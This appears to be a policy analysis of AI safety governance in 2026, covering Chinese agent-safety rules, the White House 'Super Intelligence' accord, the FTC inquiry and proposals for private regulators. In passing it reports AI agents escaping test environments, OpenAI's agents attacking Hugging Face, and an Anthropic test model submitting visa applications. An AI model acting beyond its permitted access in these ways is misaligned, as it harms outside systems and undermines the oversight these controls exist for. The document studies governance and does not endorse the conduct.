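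Chinese officials are aware of these dangers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a non-binding, government-guided risk framework that discusses weapons misuse and loss of control. CNA reports that in May 2026 three agencies issued a policy in which they named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to improve their detection and blocking of improper behaviour. On 1 September a senior CAC official called for vigilance over models that bypass test environments and attack outside systems.

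Companies may not do much about such risks until tests for them exist. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), drawing on conversations around a Shanghai conference, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people said American chip restrictions left them too little computing power for safety tests, an explanation that is plausible but also convenient for the laboratories. Conversations at a conference are weak evidence about a whole industry, and there are signs of change. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted a new safety department at ByteDance.

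The evidence supports two readings of the Chinese system, for different risks. One is that precise tests make companies comply in practice. OpenAI could publish a legal framework full of phrases like "where appropriate", but a Chinese company cannot meet a 95% refusal rate with careful drafting, and an official will question the model anyway. The other is that companies learn to satisfy the test and neglect everything else. Officials can easily recognise a forbidden political answer, so a pass rate works fairly well for censorship, but they have no equally simple way to recognise a model that could help cause a pandemic.

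China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which will be the next test of the approach. Preparatory work described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but also mentions limits on autonomy and human intervention. The drafters should not simply reuse the chatbot pass rates. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages in OpenAI's tests, and if 95% of a group that size stayed inside their test environment, 60 would still get out.

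## The White House accord of September 2026: internal controls without a legal duty

The US government has no licensing power over AI developers comparable to that of China's internet regulator, which can delay a chatbot until its answers satisfy an official. In September 2026, President Trump instead asked developers for voluntary commitments. Six companies promised to set up internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside audit and a board committee. These are most of the parts that the EU Code describes, and the companies accepted them within about a week of the first draft. The accord has no penalties, so its value depends on what the companies do next and on whether other laws give their promises some legal force.

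### What the six companies promised

Trump and six AI company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" the same day, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The executives were Elon Musk for xAI (part of SpaceX), Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended the White House meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir.

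The text takes up one page and originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The table combines those dates with the accord's wording, most of which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes:

| Part | What each company promised | Date agreed in December | What the company still decides |
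|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | What the minimum standards are |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 | Its size, budget and independence |
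| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire, what they may see and when they must finish |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the control teams and the auditors, and ensure that someone fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether it can stop a test or a release |

In some ways the accord goes further than American state law. None of the three state laws on frontier models requires a board committee, and the first mandatory audits in Illinois are not due until 2028. The accord's promise on hacking also covers models in training, whereas California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

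The internal team's independence is limited because it has to ensure both that the controls work and that problems get fixed, so it could end up judging its own repairs. That makes it a second line in the three lines model. The accord mentions "internal auditors" only in its list of people who report to the board committee, and a company could reasonably claim that its internal team also serves as its internal auditors.

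The accord also names no auditors, supervising agency or certification process, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. It prescribes no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. It also does not commit them to publish the auditors' findings, so if an auditor told a board committee that the controls do not work, the public and the government might not find out.

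### Who drafted it and who follows it up

Zuckerberg was the accord's main author, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text.

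Zuckerberg knew this kind of arrangement well from Meta's 2020 order with the FTC. The accord has similar parts but omits the order's written reviews, its limits on dismissal and the chief executive's personal certification. The head of a company drafted the accord's commitments for his own industry, and the president signed them. Companies' practices also influenced California's law, but the legislature wrote the text.

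Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He named no members, and The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* said it was unclear whether the board's decisions would have any force. On 4 October he announced a task force of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which has taken over the follow-up.

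The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks, including "model control and accountability". One working group deals with the accord, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for developers to give early warning of hacks and other incidents. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

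The six companies have accepted the same dates but start from different positions. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and the nonprofit that controls it already has a safety committee. Meta has a privacy committee, whose remit would need to grow. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and as a listed company it needs an audit committee of independent directors, which could take on the accord's work if its members understood the subject. Google's parent company and Nvidia have had such committees for years. SpaceX, Meta and Google appear to have had the most to add, since the frameworks of xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind scored lowest of the six on risk governance in SaferAI's 2025 evaluation.

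The internal team may take more work than the board committee. In SaferAI's evaluation, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All six signatories were among the twelve, so at least one signatory had described no internal audit. A company can put an existing safety team in charge of the checks by 31 December, but finding people who understand the models and did not build the controls will take longer.

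### What happened to the promises of 2023

The White House has tried this before. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in 2024. They promised to:

- test models internally and externally before release
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model
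- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws
- help users to recognise AI-generated content
- publish reports on models' abilities and limits
- study risks to society
- use AI to address major public problems

Of the 2026 signatories, only xAI had not made the earlier commitments. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir made them in 2023 but did not sign the accord. The earlier commitments dealt mainly with activities and included a promise to publish reports, which the accord lacks. The accord deals mainly with who checks those activities.

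In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into more specific actions and checked which ones each company had publicly shown it had taken. The average score was just over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

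The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero for security may still have protected its models. Some of the 16 do not build frontier models, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. But that secrecy would make it hard to check the accord's promise on hacking. The study recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify, but the accord does not require this.

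The study also cannot show how much the promises changed the companies' behavior, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested models before they signed. A high score does not guarantee safety either. OpenAI scored highest of the 16 companies, but its agents attacked Hugging Face the following year.

### How a voluntary promise can acquire legal force

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Johnson described its commitments as voluntary, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A company can be liable for what it says about a promise even if nobody can sue it for breaking the promise, so neither description settles the legal position.

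Suppose an independent auditor sees only documents chosen by one of the six companies and warns that two controls have failed. The company then announces in February 2027 that the auditor has confirmed that its controls work.

The most direct risk comes from deception law. The FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. This announcement would probably qualify, at least if customers relied on it when they gave the company's agents access to their files. A case over the accord alone would be harder to bring, because a promise about the future is generally deceptive only if the company did not intend to keep it or later implied that it had kept it. The company might also argue that it made the promise to the president and not to consumers, but according to the accord, the four layers will give customers and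 the public confidence. A case could also be brought under state law, including California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

**Securities law** lets investors sue a listed company that knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement that matters to them, if they lose money when the truth emerges. Anthropic joined Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia on the stock market in November. If a false statement appears in the documents for a company's first share sale, buyers do not have to prove intent. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Such warnings help to protect a company, unless they present something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue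 Facebook over its warnings about the misuse of data, because Facebook already knew about Cambridge Analytica.

Investors usually need a specific statement to sue over, however. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), another appeals court dismissed a suit based partly on a health insurer's general assurances about compliance and integrity, which it considered too vague for investors to rely on. In 2024, a judge let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, pursue a case against the software company SolarWinds over a web page describing specific security practices that the company allegedly did not follow. The SEC dropped the case in 2025. The accord's general language is closer to Cigna's assurances, while the February announcement is closer to SolarWinds' web page. Companies therefore have a reason to say as little as possible about their audits. Any damages would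 go to shareholders, not to the victims of a hack.

A **contract** can let a customer enforce the same promise in court. The accord is probably not a contract itself, because the companies received nothing definite in exchange. But a bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to keep an independent auditor and share a summary of each audit report. If the developer broke that term, the bank could claim damages or perhaps cancel. The federal government could include the same terms when it buys AI, much as it made contractors write affirmative action plans. A contractor that knowingly lied about compliance to get paid could owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

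**Codification** would affect the most companies, because a law could also bind Microsoft, Amazon and others that never signed. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". California's law, for example, made compulsory the safety frameworks that developers had first published voluntarily. Legislators could keep the accord's four parts and add publication, access for auditors and penalties. The danger is that they will treat Zuckerberg's draft as the natural starting point and overlook what he left out. But Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November, so the next Congress may be less attached to a text that began with a Republican Speaker.

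### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC could give the accord legal force sooner than Congress could. On 30 September, a day after the signing, it confirmed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since the summer over possible risks to consumers. The agency did not say whether it had found any violations or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

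The FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and reportedly planned to send others to third parties. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and demands records on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also reportedly intends to question senior executives under oath. With both incident and marketing records, its lawyers could compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew.

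FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he is helping six companies carry out a voluntary accord while his agency investigates at least two of them. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as apparently more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. Ferguson's two roles could conflict, but they also give him some leverage, because a company that misses the December dates may worry about how the FTC will view that.

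If the inquiry ends in a settlement, the FTC could write the accord's four parts into a consent order, add the missing details and seek penalties for breaches. The order would bind only the companies that settled.

### An industry regulator or licensed private regulators

Two proposals would give private bodies more authority than the accord does, without handing all the work to a government agency:

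| | Who writes the rules | Who can punish | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accord | Each company, with standards agreed among the signatories | Nobody, under the accord itself | A company can ignore it |
| An AI version of FINRA | An industry body, subject to approval by a federal agency | The industry body, subject to review by the agency | Enough federal supervision to make it lawful may also make it slow |
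| Regulatory markets | Government sets the outcomes, and licensed private regulators write the detailed rules | The private regulator punishes developers, and the government can withdraw the regulator's licence | Developers may choose the most lenient regulator |

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body, supervised by the SEC, that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes their rules, inspects them and can fine or expel them. In an AI version, a technical body might set testing standards, and accredited evaluators would test models before and after release. The body could order a developer to fix weak safeguards or recommend that a model lose its certification. A federal agency would approve the most important standards and make the final decision on blocking a release.

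Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks this arrangement would not last. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) recounts how Congress gave stock exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves in 1934, with the SEC able to step in if needed. After gaps appeared, Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975. The courts have also favored more government oversight. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the case, since expulsion can end a firm's business.

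An AI body that could block a model would have similar power over a developer. Frazier objects that the Constitution requires close public supervision of such power, and that the resulting approvals and appeals would take away much of the speed that makes self-regulation attractive. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI FINRA could stay both private and fast, but a weaker reason not to create one, because a private body that gradually comes under public control may still be better than voluntary promises.

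The small number of leading developers is a more practical problem. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without losing much income. An AI body funded mainly by six companies would find it much harder to punish any of them.

Frazier would instead create several smaller bodies, each supervised by an existing agency. The federal cybersecurity agency might supervise one for cyberattacks, and the health department one for biological risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre, would set minimum standards for all of them. He accepts that developers might try to choose the most lenient supervisor. It is also unclear which body would have handled the attack on Hugging Face, which was a cyberattack but began when OpenAI lost control of its agents. No existing agency specialises in loss of control.

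Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that industry standards let private companies make value judgments that belong to the public. Under their proposal, the government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to buy such services.

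For example, the government might set a maximum rate at which agents reach outside systems without permission. One private regulator might read a developer's logs with its own software, while another might send inspectors to approve each test environment. The developer would choose one of them, which could then penalise it for breaking the rules. The government would audit the regulators and could withdraw the licence of one whose clients kept exceeding the limit. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools for monitoring AI, which they doubt the public sector would build.

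Competition could also reward leniency, because companies choose and pay their private regulators. In the experiment in Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the state regulator assigned them at random and paid them from a central fund. Assigning and paying private regulators this way would remove much of the competition the proposal depends on. Hadfield and Clark rely instead on the threat of losing a licence, which works only if the government can tell when a private regulator is failing. It can do so in one of their examples, the rate at which a bank approves fraudulent transactions, because there are many transactions to count. But if a private regulator overlooked a developer's weak defences against a biological attack, the government might not find out until an attack happened.
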